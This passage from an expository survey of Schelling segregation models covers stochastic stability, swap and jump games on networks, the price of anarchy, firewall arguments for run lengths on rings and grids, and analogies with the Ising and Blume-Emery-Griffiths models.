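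This result gives white households' wish for white neighbours as much weight as any other wish. It also leaves out effects of segregation that don't depend on taste. Zhang's 2011 paper cites research linking segregation to worse schooling, employment and health among black Americans. The model therefore shows that segregation can be what residents would pay most for, but not that it is good for a city.

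The favourable conclusion about separation also depends on straight-line utility. Zhang ran the house-price model again with white households that preferred five white neighbours out of eight and were less satisfied with each one beyond that. The city still separated severely, but this outcome was no longer the best available. Only 12.5 per cent of white households had the five white neighbours they wanted, and 77 per cent had more. Grauwin and colleagues proved that, in a city of separate blocks, the potential function is proportional to total utility only with straight-line utility. With flat utility, the city also separated at the expense of total utility.

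### Objections to the result

People seldom exchange homes directly, and hardly any pay a stranger to take theirs. Grauwin and colleagues objected that Zhang's swaps require two agents to coordinate, whereas Schelling's individuals decide alone. The payments are also oddly selective, since the two partners compensate each other but ignore everyone around them. But the main result doesn't depend on swaps. In Grauwin and colleagues' own model, blocks separate even though only one agent at a time considers moving, and only to one vacant home. Bøg replaced the swaps on Young's ring with individual moves, in which a resident squeezes in between others. The separated rings were again the only stochastically stable ones, both for residents who just want one like neighbour and for those who prefer one of each type.

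Vacant homes are harder to handle mathematically. Grauwin and colleagues showed that when agents move into vacant homes and each has a neighbourhood centred on itself, a potential function exists only if utility is a straight line. Zhang can use peaked utility because every house is occupied, so only the difference between a house's worth to one type and its worth to the other matters, and that difference is a straight line. The evidence for a board with vacancies and peaked preferences therefore comes from simulations. In the house-price model, which started with 100 of its 900 homes vacant, separation emerged with every share of vacancies Zhang tried.

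A result about stochastic stability is only as reliable as its assumptions about mistakes. Bøg cites a 1996 result by the economists James Bergin and Barton Lipman, who showed that if the chance of a mistake can vary in any way from one arrangement to another, any stable arrangement can be made the long-run outcome. Both the logit rule and Bøg's model include the reasonable assumption that people are less likely to make a mistake the worse off it would leave them. Bøg also found that, for residents content with one like neighbour, separation is still the long-run outcome if all mistakes are equally likely.

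#### How long is the long run?

Bøg's strongest objection is that complete separation takes far too long. Residents who want at least one like neighbour soon form a partly separated ring, but further separation is very slow. On a ring of 100 residents, half had only like neighbours after about 4.5 opportunities to move per resident. Reaching 80 per cent took nearly 7,900 opportunities per resident, and complete separation took about 158,000, far more than anyone would have in a lifetime.

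The wait is so long because clusters tend to even out in size. Suppose each type has two clusters left. For one to disappear, its members must move to the other through harmless slips. But a randomly chosen resident is more likely to come from the larger cluster, so the smaller one tends to grow back. Using a simplified version of this process, Bøg argued that the wait grows exponentially with the number of residents, and that the same is true of Young's models.

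When residents prefer one neighbour of each type, the long-run prediction of complete separation may not match what one would see. Bøg started a ring of 100 such residents completely separated and gave them a 5 per cent chance of passing up an improvement, with smaller chances of other errors. Over ten million turns, the ring was completely separated only 0.6 per cent of the time, and each type had more than three clusters 98 per cent of the time. When one resident strays into the other type's area, it creates a mixed place beside it, and others of its type follow. Separation would dominate only if mistakes were much rarer, and it would then take even longer to arrive.

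Segregation seems to appear faster on boards. In both of Zhang's 2004 models, strongly segregated patterns appeared long before the board came close to its final state, and only the last merging of clusters was slow. The theorems are therefore a better guide to the direction a city drifts than to its condition on a given date.

#### One resident who is willing to be alone

Bøg also changed the preferences of a single resident. Everyone on the ring still likes one neighbour of each type best. Most would rather have two like neighbours than two unlike ones, but one "social activist" has the opposite preference. With that resident on the ring, the only patterns that last are perfectly mixed, with two residents in every cluster, even if nobody makes mistakes.

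The activist, who has only like neighbours on both sides, moves into the middle of a large cluster of the other type. Someone else of the activist's type, also surrounded by like neighbours, now sees a mixed place next to the activist and moves there. The two form a new cluster that splits the old one in two. The activist can then do the same elsewhere, until no large clusters are left.

This also takes time. When a tenth of the residents were activists and nobody made mistakes, rings of 100 did not become perfectly mixed within ten million turns, but they were far more mixed than rings without activists. In a run with rare mistakes, at least two-thirds of the ordinary residents had a mixed neighbourhood 92 per cent of the time.

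Activists make no difference if the other residents have Schelling's threshold preferences, because people who are content among their own type have no reason to follow. According to Bøg, activists also wouldn't matter if residents always searched the whole ring for the best place, as they do in Pancs and Vriend's model. Bøg's residents consider one randomly chosen place at a time and accept any improvement. The activists' effect also depends on the ring's rule that a newcomer can squeeze in anywhere.

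## Schelling games on networks and what equilibrium costs

Zhang's proof that mutual gains lead towards separation applies to a board where every house has the same number of neighbours. In a real town, a flat on a courtyard may have a dozen neighbours and the last house in a lane only one. Computer scientists have therefore studied location choice on a *network*, a set of places with links between neighbours. They ask whether agents who move only when they gain will ever stop moving, and how well off they end up.

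Chauhan, Lenzner and Molitor began this work in *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents* (2018) with two versions of the game. In a *swap game*, every place is occupied and two agents exchange places if both gain, so the game is in equilibrium when no such pair remains. Unlike Zhang's households, the agents cannot pay each other. In a *jump game*, some places are vacant and one agent at a time moves to a vacancy it likes better. This game is in equilibrium when no agent would gain by jumping, which is the usual Nash equilibrium.

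Chauhan and colleagues gave their agents a threshold, below which they want a larger share of like neighbours and above which they don't care. *Schelling Games on Graphs* (Elkind, Gan and colleagues, 2019) dropped the threshold, so that an agent's payoff is simply the share of its neighbours who are like it. An agent with two like neighbours out of three gets 2/3, and an agent with none gets 0. *Swap Stability in Schelling Games on Graphs* (Agarwal, Elkind and colleagues, 2019) used the same payoff for swaps. These *like-seeking* agents always want more of their own type, so it is not surprising that they separate, but they provide a simple game for studying stability.

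### A ring of six seats

Three pluses and three zeros sit on a ring of six seats, where everyone has two neighbours. Apart from rotations and reflections, there are only three arrangements (the last seat is next to the first):

```
alternating   +0+0+0
mixed         ++0+00
separated     +++000
```

On the alternating ring nobody has a like neighbour, so the total payoff is 0. If a plus swaps with the zero beside it, each gets one like neighbour out of two, and the result is the mixed ring. The plus and the zero in the third and fourth seats of the mixed ring still have payoffs of 0. If they swap, each gets 1/2 and the ring is separated. The agents in the middle of each block then have the highest possible payoff. The four at the borders have 1/2 each and can't gain by swapping, because trading places with someone of the other type would give them 1/2 or 0. Only the separated ring is an equilibrium,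 and its total payoff of 4 is the highest possible on this ring.

As on Zhang's board, a plus and a zero who are not neighbours can gain from a swap exactly when their shares of like neighbours add up to less than 1. Here both gain equally, so neither needs to be paid. Neighbours who swap are still neighbours afterwards, so they gain a little less. *Topological Influence and Locality in Swap Schelling Games* (Bilò, Bilò and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact condition for both cases.

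### When the moves stop

Chauhan and colleagues proved that if every place has the same number of neighbours, swaps always end, whatever the threshold, because each swap reduces the number of neighbouring pairs of unlike agents. They also proved that swaps end on every network if the threshold is one half or less. As on Schelling's checkerboard, this is because only agents with more unlike neighbours than like ones move.

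Neither argument covers demanding agents when places have different numbers of neighbours, because agents care about their share of like neighbours, not the number of unlike pairs. In an example from the same paper, a plus has seven neighbours, five of them pluses, and a zero elsewhere has two neighbours, both pluses. Swapping them raises the plus's share of like neighbours from 5/7 to 1 and the zero's from 0 to 2/7, but it also raises the number of unlike pairs from four to five.

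Some networks have no equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues gave an example in which five pluses and five zeros occupy ten places arranged as a tree, with one place at the top, three below it and two below each of those three.

1. At least two of the three middle places hold the same type, say pluses. Suppose each of these two pluses has a zero below it. One of the pluses can swap with the zero below the other. The plus's only neighbour is then a plus, and the zero, which had no like neighbour, gains one.
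2. So in an equilibrium one of the two middle pluses must have two pluses below it. That accounts for four of the five pluses, and the other middle plus must have a zero below it.
3. If a zero is at the top, the middle plus with two pluses below it can swap with that lower zero, and both gain.
4. If a plus is at the top, all five pluses are placed and the third branch is entirely zeros. The plus at the top, with a payoff of 2/3, can swap with the lower zero. It gets 1, and the zero gets 1/3.

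In every arrangement, two agents want to swap. Elkind and colleagues found a tree with ten agents and one vacancy that likewise has no equilibrium for jumps. They proved that a jump equilibrium always exists on a ring, a line, or a star, where one central place borders all the others.

#### Moves that go in circles

Even if an equilibrium exists, the agents may not reach it. On a board where the eight surrounding squares count, squares along an edge have five neighbours and corners three. Bilò and colleagues found four swaps near a corner that can repeat for ever. They involve two pluses, P and Q, and two zeros, Y and Z:

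| Swap | Plus's share of like neighbours | Zero's share of like neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Q with Y | 3/5 → 5/8 | 3/8 → 2/5 |
| P with Z | 1/3 → 3/8 | 5/8 → 2/3 |
| P with Y | 3/8 → 2/5 | 3/5 → 5/8 |
| Q with Z | 5/8 → 2/3 | 1/3 → 3/8 |

Everyone who swaps gains, but the third swap puts a plus beside Z, whose share falls from 2/3 to 1/3. After the fourth swap the pattern is the same as at the start, except that P and Q have traded places, as have Y and Z. Both partners in the first swap gain only 1/40, so a modest cost of moving would end the cycle.

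The cycle also disappears if only neighbours may swap, or if the board's opposite edges join so that every square has eight neighbours. The board always has an equilibrium, and the researchers showed how to build one by filling the board from one corner. Chauhan and colleagues found that jump games can also cycle for some thresholds when agents who have reached their threshold also try to live close to a favourite place. This can happen even if everyone has the same favourite.

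The cycles arise because a move changes other people's payoffs. *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who care how many neighbours they have but not who those neighbours are. A swap then affects only the two partners' payoffs, so each swap raises the total payoff and the swaps must end, on any network. A jump changes how many neighbours other agents have, and a jump game of this kind may have no equilibrium. If one agent on a line of places wants a neighbour and the other wants none, the first keeps moving next to the second, who keeps moving away, like Ruth and the teacher in the canteen.

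### How hard it is to tell whether an equilibrium exists

It is easy to check whether a given arrangement is an equilibrium by testing every pair of agents. Finding out whether a network has any equilibrium is much harder. Agarwal and colleagues proved that this problem is *NP-complete*, so no known method solves it quickly in every case, and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other NP-complete problem.

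Their proof starts from a classic hard problem, finding a group of a given size in a network whose members are all linked to one another. They added places around the network so that, if such a group exists, the pluses can settle in it and the game has an equilibrium. If no such group exists, five pluses and five zeros end up on a copy of the ten-place tree, where they can never settle. So anyone who could quickly tell whether the game has an equilibrium could also solve the classic problem quickly.

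This construction needs "stubborn" agents who never leave their places. Kreisel, Boehmer and colleagues proved in *Equilibria in Schelling Games* (2021) that the question is just as hard, for both swaps and jumps, when every agent is willing to move. Elkind and colleagues showed that it can be settled in reasonable time for jumps on a tree if there are few types of agent.

Kreisel and colleagues also asked how robust swap equilibria are when residents leave and their homes stay empty. On a line of places, some equilibria survive any number of departures, while others can break after just one. On a grid where each place has up to four neighbours, two departures can break even the most robust equilibrium.

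### The price of anarchy

The *price of anarchy* measures how much agents can lose when each acts in their own interest. It is the best achievable total payoff divided by the total payoff in the worst equilibrium. On the ring of six it is 1. On a ring of eight, `++00++00` is an equilibrium in which everyone has a payoff of 1/2, for a total of 4. Two blocks of four give a total of 6, so the ratio is 1.5. On a ring of 100 with equal groups, alternating pairs give a total of 50 and two blocks give 98, so the ratio is 1.96.

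The price of anarchy can be far higher if one type is small. Suppose 98 pluses and two zeros fill a star with 100 places, with a zero in the centre. The central zero has a payoff of 1/99, the other zero has 1, and all the pluses have 0. Any plus would gain by swapping with the central zero, but that zero would lose its only like neighbour, so it refuses. With a plus in the centre, the total payoff would be 97 times as high. Agarwal and colleagues used this example to show that, with at least two agents of each type, the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to the number of agents.

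Agarwal and colleagues proved that in a swap game with two equal groups, the price of anarchy (the highest possible total utility divided by the total in the worst equilibrium) is at most 4 on any network, and they gave an example where it is just over 2. Bilò and colleagues lowered the upper limit to 3. With three or more types there is no limit. Agarwal and colleagues found an equilibrium for six agents of three types in which nobody has a like neighbour, though everyone would have one in another arrangement.

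Elkind and colleagues proved that when people move by jumping to vacant places and the two groups are equal in size, the price of anarchy (the best possible average payoff divided by the average in the worst equilibrium) is about 2. The proof considers a vacancy with occupied places next to it. Suppose a share *x* of the people around it are pluses. In an equilibrium nobody wants to move there, so every plus already has a payoff of at least roughly *x*, and every zero at least roughly 1 − *x*. The average over two equal groups is then at least about one half, and no arrangement can give more than 1.

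#### What counts as a good result

The word "price" can mislead here. On the ring of eight, the equilibrium with the lower total payoff gives everyone one neighbour of each type, and the highest total comes from two solid blocks. More generally, if all places have the same number of neighbours, the total payoff is proportional to the number of neighbouring pairs of the same type, so the most separated arrangement has the highest total and is always an equilibrium.

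Agarwal and colleagues therefore also counted the agents with at least one unlike neighbour, a number they called the *degree of integration*. The results were much worse by this measure. In one tree with 101 places, all 101 agents could have an unlike neighbour, but in the only equilibrium just two do. On a line, the best equilibrium is much closer to the maximum. If both groups are large, arranging them in blocks of two or three gives at least about two-thirds of the maximum.

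### When agents prefer a mixture

Bilò, Bilò and colleagues (2022), in *Tolerance is Necessary for Stability*, instead gave agents a payoff that peaks when a certain share of their neighbourhood is of their own type and falls to zero when all of it is. Agents count themselves in their neighbourhood, so on a ring the share can be 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The two sides of the payoff curve mirror each other, except that one may be stretched.

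When the peak is above one half, so that agents want to be in a moderate majority, the agents on the ring of six cycle through all three arrangements and never settle. On the separated ring, the agent in the middle of each block has a payoff of zero. These two agents swap, and the ring becomes the alternating one, where everyone's share is 1/3. Everyone prefers 2/3, so two neighbours swap, which gives the mixed ring. The plus and the zero in its third and fourth seats then swap for the same reason, and the ring is separated again.

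When the peak is exactly one half, agents value 1/3 and 2/3 equally. No agent on the alternating or mixed ring can gain, so both are equilibria, and only the separated ring breaks up. This reverses the result for like-seeking agents.

The researchers proved that with a peak at one half or below, swaps always end if no two places differ by more than one in their number of neighbours. Each swap also reduces the number of like pairs, so the agents move towards mixture, as Pancs and Vriend's boards with the symmetric payoff would suggest. On other networks the swaps can still cycle. But with the peak at one half, an equilibrium exists whenever the smaller group can spread out so that no two of its members are neighbours. This is possible on every tree, including the ten-place tree that had no equilibrium for like-seeking agents. For any peak above one half, an equilibrium may not exist, as the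 ring of six shows. The paper's title therefore overstates the result a little, because tolerance is necessary to guarantee stability, but some intolerant populations may settle too.

Bilò and colleagues also measured the price of anarchy by the number of agents with an unlike neighbour. This ratio can't exceed the largest number of neighbours that any place has. On a grid where each place has four neighbours, even the worst equilibrium therefore has at least a quarter as many such agents as the best arrangement. Computing an arrangement that comes close to the best is NP-hard even if every place has only three neighbours.

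Vacancies make these games less stable. *Single-Peaked Jump Schelling Games* (Friedrich, Lenzner and colleagues, 2023) shows that with a peak at one half or above, a jump game may have no equilibrium even on a line or a ring. On networks where all places have the same number of neighbours, jumps can cycle wherever the peak is, and with a peak at one half, they can do so with a single vacancy. A planner could recommend one move at a time, choosing only moves that people will want to make, but finding a sequence of such moves that ends in an equilibrium is NP-hard. On some trees, even the best equilibrium falls short of the ideal by a factor that grows with the number of agents. In the swap version with the peak at one half, the best equilibrium on a tree is always within a factor of 2 of the ideal.

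Other researchers have studied agents who want as many unlike neighbours as possible. *Variety-Seeking Jump Games on Graphs* (2025) instead sets an agent's payoff to the number of types other than its own among its neighbours. With only two types, each agent wants at least one unlike neighbour and doesn't care about the rest. Agents jump only from places with no unlike neighbours to places with at least one, so every jump increases the number of pairs of unlike neighbours, and the jumps must end. A very weak wish for variety is enough for stability, provided that no agent minds being outnumbered.

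### Selfish movers, considerate movers and a tax

Grauwin and colleagues compared movers who consider only their own payoff with movers who consider everyone's, in a city of blocks with one type of resident. Jensen and colleagues later added a few altruists to the same city. A model can also have every mover give a little weight to other people's payoffs.

Let *ρ* be the share of a block's places that people occupy. Each resident's payoff is 2*ρ* up to half full and 2(1 − *ρ*) beyond that, and half of all the places in the city are occupied. If every block is half full, everyone has the highest payoff, 1. But suppose a block happens to lose two residents. Those who remain can gain by moving to another block, even though their arrival makes that block slightly more than half full. Each departure lowers the payoff of those who stay, so people keep leaving until the block is empty and the others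 are more than half full.

Now let each mover count its own gain plus *α* times the total gain or loss of everybody else. If *α* is 0 the mover is selfish, and if it is 1 the mover acts for the whole city. As in Zhang's model, if mistakes are rare, the city spends nearly all its time where a potential function is highest. For selfish movers, this function adds up the payoffs that residents of each block would have received if they had arrived one after another. Per resident of a block that is more than half full, it equals 2 − *ρ* − 1/(2*ρ*). For movers who act for the city, it is the actual payoff, 2(1 − *ρ*). In between, the city maximises

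(1 − *α*)(2 − *ρ* − 1/(2*ρ*)) + 2*α*(1 − *ρ*)

The maximum is at *ρ* = √((1 − *α*)/(2(1 + *α*))) when *α* is below one third. Once *α* reaches one third, occupied blocks are exactly half full.

| Weight on others' payoffs (*α*) | How full the occupied blocks are | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 64% | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 58% | 0.85 |
| 1/3 or more | 50% | 1 |

People therefore need to give others only a third of the weight they give themselves for the city to reach its best arrangement. A tax could have the same effect on selfish people if it charged each mover a third of the net loss the move causes others and paid out a third of any net benefit. Unlike the flat rewards for integrating moves that Pancs and Vriend rejected, the amount would depend on the move's effect on others. To set it, the city would need to know how much each resident cares about crowding.

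### Improving a neighbourhood

A city can also change the neighbourhoods themselves by building a park or a school. Gairing, Vetta and Zhao (2026) showed in *Cities at Play* that this can backfire. In their model, each neighbourhood has a payoff that typically rises with its population at first and then falls as the place becomes crowded.

Two neighbourhoods each have room for the whole population. The payoff for living in either is 0.01 when it is empty, 1 when half the population lives there and 0 when everyone does. People divide evenly, and everyone gets 1. Then the city improves one neighbourhood, raising its payoff by 0.02 at every population, to 0.03, 1.02 and 0.02. A few people move there, which leaves the old neighbourhood too empty and the improved one too crowded. Both get worse at nearly the same rate, but the improved one stays slightly ahead, so people keep moving. When only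 a quarter of the population remains in the old neighbourhood, they get 0.505 and the others get 0.52. In the end everyone lives in the improved neighbourhood and gets 0.02. The researchers compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows all the traffic.

An equally small improvement to the other neighbourhood undoes the damage. More generally, if opt is the highest total payoff a city could achieve, well-chosen improvements costing at most 0.81*ε*² × opt ensure that every equilibrium has a total payoff of at least *ε* × opt. Guaranteeing a tenth of the optimum therefore costs at most 0.81 per cent of it, and guaranteeing half costs at most about 20 per cent. Gairing and colleagues found cities where the cost is at least 0.12*ε*² × opt, so no plan could do much better in every case. Reaching the same total with cash payments would typically cost about as much as the total itself.

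If every neighbourhood offers newcomers at least a modest payoff, nobody will stay anywhere for less. Payoffs typically fall below that level only when a neighbourhood is nearly empty or nearly full. Raising them to that level fills in a thin triangle under the payoff curve. The formula contains a square because the triangle's width and height both shrink with *ε*.

The trade-off depends on the researchers' assumption that raising everyone's payoff in a neighbourhood costs roughly the same whether few or many people live there. This is plausible for a road or a playground, but less so for services that cost more with each resident. The cheapest guarantee is the weakest, and a tenth of the optimum is still a poor result. The model also has only one type of agent. The researchers suggest treating the occupants of the remaining places as a second type, but the total payoff then counts only the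 first type.

### Worst cases and ordinary cities

Upper limits on the price of anarchy apply to every network that meets their conditions. For example, when two equal groups of like-seeking agents play a jump game, no equilibrium on any network is much worse than half the optimum. Examples with a very high price of anarchy show only what is possible. One of these networks, the star, has a central place that borders 99 others, which border nothing else, and no residential district is laid out like that. On a grid where each place has up to four neighbours and each type has at least two agents, Bilò and colleagues found that the price of anarchy for swap games is 2.

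Results about missing equilibria and endless cycles have the same limitation. A tree without an equilibrium doesn't imply that most street plans lack one, and a cycle needs particular people to move in a particular order. When Chauhan and colleagues simulated their game with 5,000 agents of each type and a threshold of one half, the agents reached equilibria with about as much separation as in Schelling's original model. NP-hardness rules out a method that works quickly on all networks, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution. It doesn't mean that an ordinary city is hard to analyse, or that its residents have to solve a hard problem.

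A worst case also doesn't show which equilibrium people are likely to reach. The ring of 100 has equilibria with 50 clusters and equilibria with two, and the price of anarchy depends only on the worst one. To estimate how separated a city will usually become, researchers have to start from random arrangements and follow people's moves.

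## How large the separated areas grow: theorems and computer simulation

On Schelling's row, the clusters were about three times as long as the distance over which his agents looked. He could not tell whether the size of clusters depends on the size of the neighbourhood or the size of the city. If a million people each care only about the nearest hundred homes, their moves might produce separated streets, separated districts or a city split in half. Young and Zhang proved that the city ends up split in half, but only in the very long run and only if people sometimes make mistakes. Since 2012, mathematicians and computer scientists have proved what happens when agents start from a random arrangement and never make mistakes.

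### A ring where everyone wants at least half

In *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation* (2012), Brandt, Immorlica and colleagues placed agents on a ring and assigned each agent one of two types by coin toss. An agent's neighbourhood consists of itself and the *w* agents on either side, 2*w* + 1 in all. The agent is content if at least half of its neighbourhood is of its own type. At each step, two randomly chosen discontented agents of opposite types swap places.

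On a large enough ring, the swaps almost certainly stop. The average *run*, an unbroken row of one type, is then at most a fixed multiple of *w*². This limit does not depend on the size of the city, so runs are about as long on a ring of a billion agents as on a ring of a million. Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues report in *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (2015) that a later proof showed the average run to be only proportional to *w*.

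The proof by Brandt and colleagues relies on *firewalls*, which are rows of at least *w* + 1 agents of one type. Each agent in a firewall has at least *w* like neighbours, so, counting itself, it is in the majority whatever happens outside and never moves. An agent of the other type right beside the firewall has *w* unlike neighbours on that side, so it can be content only if it belongs to a firewall of its own type. Otherwise it will swap when it gets the chance, and its replacement lengthens the firewall. Firewalls therefore grow until they meet firewalls of the other type, and the length of the runs depends on how far apart firewalls start.

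Firewalls start in stretches where the coin tosses gave one type a surplus of about √*w* in every neighbourhood. Such surpluses are common, since 2*w* + 1 tosses typically miss an even split by about that much. The minority agents in the stretch are discontented and leave when their turn comes. The stretch becomes a firewall unless too many agents of the majority type just outside its ends leave first.

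An old theorem about elections gives the chance of this. If the winner gets *a* votes and the loser *b*, and officials count the votes in random order, the winner leads throughout the count with probability (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*). Here the lead is about √*w* out of roughly *w* votes, so each end of the stretch holds with probability about 1/√*w*, and both hold with probability about 1/*w*. One would therefore have to search about *w* stretches to find a firewall. Each stretch is a few times *w* long, so the distance is about *w*².

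Brandt and colleagues described the finished ring as nearly integrated. This is true of the city as a whole but less true for individual residents, because runs several times as long as *w* leave many agents with no unlike neighbour. On Schelling's row, 30 of the 70 agents had none.

### More tolerance, larger separated areas

Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye (2013), in *Digital morphogenesis via Schelling segregation*, studied the same ring with other thresholds. Their results hold if *w* is large and the ring is far larger still:

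| Threshold (share of the neighbourhood) | Runs on the finished ring |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.353 | Short, because hardly anyone ever moves |
| Between 0.353 and 0.5 | Exponentially long in *w* |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most about *w*² |
| Above 0.5 | One run of each type |

When everyone's threshold is between 0.353 and 0.5, the separated areas get longer as the agents become more tolerant. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, for example, makes them vastly longer.

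The reason is that tolerant agents are rarely discontented. In one of the paper's simulations, each of 100,000 agents had 60 neighbours on either side. Treating each agent's type as a coin toss, about 46,000 agents start out discontented if the threshold is 0.5, about 220 if it is 0.38, and probably none if it is 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, firewalls of both types form close together and soon block one another. With 0.38, the few discontented agents are far apart. Some of them start a firewall, which spreads through areas where everyone was content, because each new member makes the next agent of the other type discontented. It stops only when it meets a firewall of the other type that started similarly far away.

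If the threshold is low enough, something else stops a firewall first. A *stable stretch* is a row of *w* + 1 places with so many agents of one type that they would stay content even if everyone outside belonged to the other type. Barmpalias and colleagues calculated how common these are in a random ring. Each time *w* increases by one, the number of discontented agents per stable stretch is multiplied by roughly

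(½ − *τ*)^(1 − 2*τ*) / (1 − *τ*)^(2 − 2*τ*)

where *τ* is the threshold. At 0.3 the factor is 0.87, so in large neighbourhoods stable stretches far outnumber discontented agents and hem them in. At 0.4 the factor is 1.16, and firewalls can travel a long way before anything blocks them. The factor equals 1 at 0.353.

#### The same effect on a board

Immorlica and colleagues proved a similar result for a board with no vacancies and with opposite edges joined. Each neighbourhood is a square block that extends *w* squares in every direction from the agent. A discontented agent changes type when its turn comes, which can represent a household leaving the city and a household of the other type taking its home. If the threshold is (1 − *ε*)/2 and *ε* is small, the largest single-type block around a random agent has an expected radius of at least e^(*cε*²*w*²), where *c* is a constant. This lower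 bound is exponential in the area of a neighbourhood, and it also grows with *ε*, which measures how far the threshold is below one half.

The share of agents who start out discontented shows how quickly the places where separation can begin become rare:

| Threshold | Neighbourhood of 11 × 11 squares | Neighbourhood of 21 × 21 squares |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 12% | 1.6% |
| 40% | 1.1% | 0.001% |

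On the ring, a discontented agent has a fair chance of starting a firewall. On the board, most discontented agents cause only a few changes before everyone nearby is content again. Separation spreads from places where the starting mixture is slightly more lopsided, and Immorlica and colleagues call these places *viral*. At a threshold of 45 per cent, an agent is discontented if the other type outnumbers its own by more than 10 per cent of the neighbourhood's occupants, and the place is viral if the lead exceeds 11 per cent. Viral places are therefore rarer than discontented agents, but they still appear.

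The patch of the board around a viral agent is likely to become all one type. Agents of the other type along its edge then become discontented and change type too, so the patch spreads. An agent ends up in whichever type's patch reaches it first. Because patches start exponentially far apart, that patch has usually grown enormous by then, and a patch that large never breaks up.

*Self-organized Segregation on the Grid* (2017) extended the result to thresholds between about 0.433 and 0.567, except exactly one half. Between 0.344 and 0.433, the areas are almost single-type, with the other type's share approaching zero as neighbourhoods grow. Those theorems concerned expected size, which a few huge areas could make large even if most agents were in small ones. In *Improved Intolerance Intervals and Size Bounds for a Schelling-Type Spin System*, Omidvar and Franceschetti (2018) proved that for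 thresholds from 0.433 to 0.567, any given agent almost surely ends up in a large single-type area.

#### How far the theorems apply

The theorems describe very large neighbourhoods in far larger cities. With a threshold of 40 per cent and neighbourhoods of 21 by 21 squares, only about one agent in 96,000 starts out discontented, so a city of 100,000 homes may have no place where separation could start. In very small neighbourhoods, the contrast between thresholds disappears. If an agent counts itself and eight neighbours, thresholds of 45 and 50 per cent both require at least five of the nine to be of the agent's own type.

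The board results also require both types to have the same threshold. According to Immorlica and colleagues, Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye showed in 2015 that if the thresholds differ, the less tolerant type can take over almost the whole board. This can happen because agents on these boards change type instead of swapping places. Barmpalias and colleagues also proved that if both thresholds are below a quarter, the board hardly changes. Greater tolerance therefore enlarges the separated areas only within a middle range of thresholds.

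### Magnets, liquids and alloys

If the threshold is exactly one half and discontented agents change type one at a time, the model is the same as the *Ising model* of a magnet at absolute zero, which physicists already knew. Each point of a grid holds a tiny magnet that points up or down, and neighbouring magnets have less energy if they point the same way. Heat makes magnets flip at random, so most of them point the same way only below a certain temperature.

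In 2006 the physicist Dejan Vinković and the economist Alan Kirman compared Schelling's clusters to liquids. Surface tension shrinks a drop's surface, and similarly the border between the types becomes shorter and smoother as discontented agents leave it. If agents move only to better places, the pattern stalls with many clusters remaining. If contented agents also move between equally good places, the clusters merge until each type has one, much as they do under flat utility on Pancs and Vriend's large board.

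Clark and Fossett (2008) replied in *Understanding the social context of the Schelling Segregation model* that social scientists had already worked out a mathematical basis for the model, and that the comparison with physics does not address the social dynamics behind it. Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues (2009) noted another difference in *Competition between collective and individual dynamics*, which is that physicists assume particles optimise the energy of the whole system, whereas economic agents maximise their own utility.

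#### An energy for Schelling's board

Gauvin, Vannimenus and Nadal (2009), in *Phase diagram of a Schelling segregation model*, found that the comparison becomes exact if only discontented agents move, and only to acceptable vacancies. Let *T* be the highest share of unlike neighbours that an agent accepts, and give an agent with *s* like and *d* unlike neighbours the score

*d* − *T*(*s* + *d*)

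The score is positive if the agent is discontented and zero or negative if it is content, so every move lowers the mover's score. Because being neighbours is mutual, the other agents' scores fall by the same amount in total. The sum of all scores therefore falls with every move until the moves end, whatever the threshold. This sum is the energy of the Blume-Emery-Griffiths model, which physicists use for alloys and mixtures with vacancies. If *T* is one half, the sum is the number of unlike pairs minus the number of like pairs, the same quantity that always falls on Schelling's checkerboard.

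The comparison breaks down in Gauvin and colleagues' own simulations, because contented agents also move there and can raise the energy. The researchers ran the model on boards of 50 by 50 squares and varied the tolerance and the share of vacant squares. When there were few vacancies, they found three regimes with abrupt jumps between them:

| Tolerance | Finished board | Vacancies that agents of one type reject |
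|---|---|---|
| Low | Mixed and frozen | All |
| Intermediate | Two clusters | About half |
| High | Mixed | Almost none |

Agents with very low tolerance cannot find an acceptable vacancy, so they are unhappy but stuck in the mixed arrangement where they began. Agents with high tolerance accept nearly every vacancy and keep moving at random, so the city is mixed in that case too. When more than about 56 per cent of the squares were vacant, the boundary between separated and mixed boards disappeared, and the types formed small clusters with empty space between them.

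*Schelling segregation in an open city* (2010) studies a later version of the model in which agents may enter or leave the city. It reports that this version behaves identically to the Blume-Emery-Griffiths model at zero temperature, with some moves forbidden. Depending on how attractive the city is and how tolerant the agents are, the city fills up, mostly empties, or keeps a strip of vacant homes between the two types of agent.

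#### Does a small change travel across the city?

An Ising magnet at its critical temperature has aligned regions of every size, and a flip in one place can affect magnets at any distance. Some researchers have thought that Schelling's board behaves the same way at the threshold where it changes from mixed to separated. Rifaki (2026) tested this in *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model*, using more than 12,500 runs on boards of up to 320 by 320 squares. A tenth of the squares were vacant, and discontented agents moved to random vacancies.

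The change happened at a threshold of about 0.275 on boards of every size, whereas at an Ising-like critical point the threshold would shift as the board grew. The differences between runs shrank in proportion to the number of squares, as expected if distant parts of the board developed independently. The distance over which neighbourhoods resembled one another stayed between about three and six squares.

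Rifaki explained the jump by counting how many other agents become discontented when one agent leaves. If each departure makes an average of *R* others discontented, and they leave in turn, the chain has 1/(1 − *R*) members on average. *R* is 0.29 at a threshold of 0.25 and 0.37 at 0.3, so chains average 1.4 to 1.6 moves. Rifaki tested this by relocating one contented agent on a finished board, 2,000 times for each threshold. Most relocations set off no further moves. The formula was accurate to within about 15 per cent up to a threshold of 0.325, but at 0.375 and above it overestimated the length of the chains by a factor of about two.

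The jump is sharp because an agent has at most eight neighbours, so only a few shares of like neighbours are possible. Once the threshold passes a quarter, agents with two like neighbours out of eight become discontented, and the share of discontented agents on a random board rises from 6 to 11 per cent. It jumps again when the threshold is just above two-sevenths. Rifaki also tried neighbourhoods of up to 168 agents, where the possible shares are much closer together, and still found no critical point.

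Large clusters could still form under other rules. Gauvin and colleagues let satisfied agents move, so clusters can keep merging after everyone is satisfied, whereas on Rifaki's boards the moves stop.

### Which rules matter

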